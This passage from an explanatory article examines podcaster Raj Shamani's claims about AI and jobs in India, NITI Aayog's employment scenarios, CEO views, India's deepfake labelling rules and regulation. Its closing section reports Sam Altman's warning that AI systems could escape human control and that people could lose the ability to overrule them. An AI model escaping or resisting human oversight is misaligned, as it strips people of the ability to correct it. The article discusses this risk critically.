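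Greater ambition protects jobs only if teams take on enough extra projects to offset the labour AI saves on each one, and Shamani is betting that they will. Suppose ten people finish ten projects a year, and AI halves the labour each project takes. If the team now does 20 projects, it still needs ten people. If it does 30, it has to hire five more, but if it does only 15, it needs seven or eight people.

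### From one company to a whole economy

Ambition probably did grow that fast at Figuring Out Media, which has nearly 200 employees. But its audience was growing quickly too, and a company in that position tends to hire whether or not it uses AI, so Shamani's example doesn't show whether the hiring came from greater ambition or a larger audience.

Even if AI led his company to hire, the same tools could cut jobs elsewhere. A publisher with falling sales has no use for twice as many projects, so it might use AI to do the same work with fewer people. Translators and voice actors may lose work from clients who used to pay for dubbing. Viewers' time is also limited, and some of the hours they spend on *Figuring Out* would otherwise have gone to another show or a television channel. None of these losses would appear in Shamani's accounts, and the success stories told at technology summits rarely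 come from shrinking companies.

### Ambition and the one-person company

Shamani's prediction of solo unicorns is in tension with these views. If one founder can run a billion-dollar company alone, AI has taken over work that would once have required hundreds of employees.

The two claims are easy to reconcile if he is talking only about ambition, because a person who attempts alone what used to take a hundred people has become more ambitious. But this reading doesn't address the other ninety-nine people's worry about losing their jobs.

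Both claims could also be true of jobs, under certain conditions. Solo unicorns might be rare, while most companies keep hiring because demand for their work grows faster than their productivity. Or one-person companies might help other businesses start and hire. Ben Broca's one-person company, for example, has 10,000 paying customers for its AI tools. If one in a hundred of them hired someone they could not otherwise afford, that would create 100 jobs, probably more than a conventional software company with the same revenue would provide. If they used the tools to avoid hiring, there would be fewer jobs. Customers might also spend what they save on things that still take a lot of human labour, such as childcare or restaurant meals.

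These conditions concern the total number of jobs. Even if that total did not fall, the new jobs might go to different people, in different cities, at lower pay, and a larger share of income might go to the founders.

### India's technology jobs

The most useful figures for India are in NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, which the government's policy think tank released in October 2025 with the consultancy BCG and the industry body Nasscom. It sets out two scenarios for 2031, in millions of jobs:

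| Workforce | 2023 | 2031, low | 2031, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5 to 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Customer service | 2 to 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

One of the forewords gives a figure of up to 4 million new opportunities in technology, while the main text gives 2 million more jobs. The 4 million figure equals the gap between the two scenarios, so it seems to include jobs saved as well as jobs added. Only the 2 million figure measures growth from 2023.

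The calculation behind the technology figures is similar to the ten-person team example. NITI Aayog expects the revenue of India's IT services companies to grow by 3% to 9% a year, and the price clients pay per full-time worker to rise by 5% to 8%. Employment grows only if revenue grows faster than that price. If revenue rises 9% and the price 5%, companies would need almost 4% more workers each year. If revenue rises 3% and the price 8%, they would need almost 5% fewer. Shamani's claim is right about this industry in the first case but wrong in the second, and NITI Aayog considers both plausible.

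The low scenario is what NITI Aayog expects if India carries on as usual. The high scenario is closer to a target than a forecast, because it assumes that government, universities and companies together teach AI at every level of education, retrain existing workers and attract AI specialists to India. Five of the seven members of the expert council were executives at technology or outsourcing companies. They know the work well, but their companies would also benefit if the public paid to train their staff.

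Some details support Shamani's view. AI can now soften a speaker's accent and translate during a call, which lets companies move customer-service work to India from countries where it used to need local staff. This would add jobs in India, but not worldwide. IT companies are also winning work outside their clients' usual technology budgets, for example in drug discovery. This is close to what Shamani means by ambition.

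In more than 35 pilot projects that BCG studied, AI also raised productivity in software development by 10% to 20% overall, and by as much as 50% to 60% on simple applications. Coding agents have improved a lot since those pilots, so the gains are probably larger now, and demand would have to grow faster to keep the same number of people employed.

The outlook is worst for beginners, who make up much of Shamani's audience. NITI Aayog illustrates this with Rekha, a junior software tester in Pune, and Aman, a first-line support agent in Chennai. AI can already do most of Rekha's core tasks, such as designing and running tests, and NITI Aayog judges that it could replace Aman altogether. Aman might move up to more complex support work, which requires more patience and empathy. But companies need fewer people at that level, and newcomers usually reach it by first doing the work that AI could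 take over. India could end up with 10 million technology jobs and still have fewer openings for new graduates.

### The disagreement among chief executives

Indian business leaders disagree about how AI will change jobs, as ThePrint's *India's CEOs agree AI will transform jobs. They disagree on how* (2026) showed in July. Vijay Shekhar Sharma, who runs the payments company Paytm, holds the view closest to Shamani's. He told the same February summit that AI would bring "AI-led abundance", not job loss. Yet in July 2025 he had said that companies would sooner or later use AI as an employee, or even as a chief financial officer. There is much the same tension between Shamani's idea that AI enlarges ambition and his idea of billion-dollar companies run by one person.

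Kunal Shah, founder of the financial app CRED, is gloomier about beginners' prospects. He predicted that a lack of entry-level jobs may "force freshers to become entrepreneurs" (freshers are new graduates). Shamani also expects more young people to work for themselves, but he sees this as an opportunity, while Shah may see it as a last resort. Mukesh Kumar, founder of convverse.ai, replied to Shah that a curious fresher with AI tools can add a lot of value. That may be true, but it doesn't mean there will be enough entry-level jobs.

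Shah has also written that AI has turned everyone into QA (quality assurance), the work of checking what others have made. This probably doesn't conflict with NITI Aayog's example of Rekha, who runs routine tests in a QA job, because Shah means the judgement to tell good work from bad. Shamani also wants people to keep the final judgement, but they have to learn that judgement first, and many Indian engineers have learned it in a first job like Rekha's.

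In 2023 Nithin Kamath, the founder of the brokerage Zerodha, promised that the company would not fire anyone merely because new technology had made their job redundant. This is more reassuring to an employee than a prediction about ambition, but it covers only people already at Zerodha, and the company could still hire fewer beginners.

Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, takes seriously a possibility that Shamani's answer rules out, that technology will produce plenty without producing jobs. Societies would then have to decide how people get a share of that plenty, he wrote. He expects some to choose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and others to turn to work done for its own sake, such as caring for relatives, music or farming. One critic asked whether it was hypocritical for a man who earns dollars from software to recommend such work to the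 young.

The argument continued in October. Rediff's *Nandan Nilekani* (2026) reports that Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT-services giant Infosys, called fears of job losses in the industry "hogwash" and "disaster marketing". He argued that companies adopting AI will pay IT firms to help with the complicated reorganisation it requires, and that AI will create new types of jobs, especially in small businesses. His first argument is a sound reason to expect more revenue for companies like his, but a weaker reason to expect more employees, since Infosys can use AI on those projects too.

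Neither Shamani nor any of these men is a neutral judge. Judging by the evidence from India, his claim could come true if demand grows fast enough, and he would do better to present it to young people as a possibility than as a fact.

### Deepfakes, sexual images and misinformation

Shamani also warns about deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, videos or recordings of things a person never did or said), sexual images made without consent, and misinformation. He wants strict limits on misuse and clear labels on AI-made material.

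In November 2025 the Delhi High Court granted Shamani an order against people who were using his name, face and voice without permission, including in AI-made content. A podcaster is an easy target because anyone who wants to copy his voice can use hundreds of hours of clear recordings. Shamani's followers are also used to hearing him talk about money, which would make a fake investment tip more convincing.

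Labels would help with some of these dangers more than others. A viewer who sees a politician's speech labelled as synthetic has good reason not to believe it. But a fake sexual image humiliates its victim even if everyone knows it is fake, so the only useful remedies are to prevent it, remove it quickly and punish whoever made it. Fraudsters can avoid labels by using software that doesn't add them or by cropping them out, and once people expect labels, they may be more likely to trust a fake that has none.

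The Indian government already requires labels. It amended its Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026, six days before the summit opened, and the changes took effect on 20 February. Services that let people create realistic synthetic images, video or audio must label the results prominently and, where technically feasible, embed data that help trace their origin. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label synthetic uploads.

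The amended rules also shorten the deadlines for removing content. Platforms now have two hours, down from 24, to act on a complaint about a sexual image shared without consent. They have three hours, down from 36, to take down illegal material after a court or government order.

The rules don't require labels for routine AI editing or for AI translation that doesn't change the substance of a recording. The dubbed versions of *Figuring Out* are probably exempt, though this is less clear if they use a synthetic copy of a guest's voice. Labelling the dubbed tracks voluntarily would be easy and would fit what Shamani asks of others.

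### How much regulation

Shamani warns that too much regulation could kill innovation. This was a common position at the summit. The Pioneer reported that speakers in other sessions also called for safeguards that would not stifle competitiveness.

His warning is consistent with his call for strict limits if he wants the government to restrict how people use AI but interfere less with how companies build it. A law against fake sexual images costs an honest start-up almost nothing. Labelling and rapid removal cost more, because someone has to build the labelling system and answer complaints at night. Google can easily afford that, but a two-person company in Indore might not be able to, so his warning has some merit for the founders of small companies he wants to encourage.

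A platform with three hours to respond will also sometimes remove satire or accurate reporting because it has no time to check. This harms free expression more than innovation, and it results from the kind of strictness that Shamani favours.

Almost everybody agrees with his position, since few people want either too much regulation or none. In his reported remarks, he doesn't identify a rule that he thinks goes too far or say who should pay when an AI product causes harm, so it is hard to tell whether he would support the February rules as they stand.

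### The Altman interview and catastrophic risk

Shamani's interview with Sam Altman in late 2026 was a good opportunity to go beyond these everyday dangers. The press mostly covered Altman's side of the conversation. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman tells Raj Shamani he misses anonymous coffee shop visits* (2026) reports a personal moment in which Altman said he now has two security guards next to him.

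TechRadar's *We can't get it back*, published on 5 November, covers the more serious part. Altman described two ways AI could go badly wrong. In the first, people deliberately or accidentally give up control of the future to systems far more capable than they are, and can't recover it. In the second, one person, company or country becomes much too powerful. These are unusual warnings from the head of OpenAI, who is helping to build such systems and could gain power from them, although he has given similar warnings for years.

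Both fears are Altman's. TechRadar quotes them without the question that prompted them, so it isn't clear whether Shamani asked about catastrophe or Altman brought it up, or whether Shamani challenged the answer. It also isn't clear what, if anything, Shamani asked or said about jobs, safety and human control in the rest of the interview.

His known remedies would do little about either fear. Labels and limits on misuse deal with people who use AI to hurt others, but an AI system could escape human control without anyone misusing it. His advice to keep the final judgement works only if people can still overrule the system. Altman's second fear is relevant to Shamani's hopes for India, because a country that builds on foreign models has less power over the companies that own them.

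Shamani has made no known statement on catastrophic risk from AI, but this doesn't mean he dismisses it. He may have discussed it in one of his hundreds of episodes, many of which are hours long. His best-reported remarks come from a talk about practical tools, where a speaker would have little reason to bring up humans losing control of AI.
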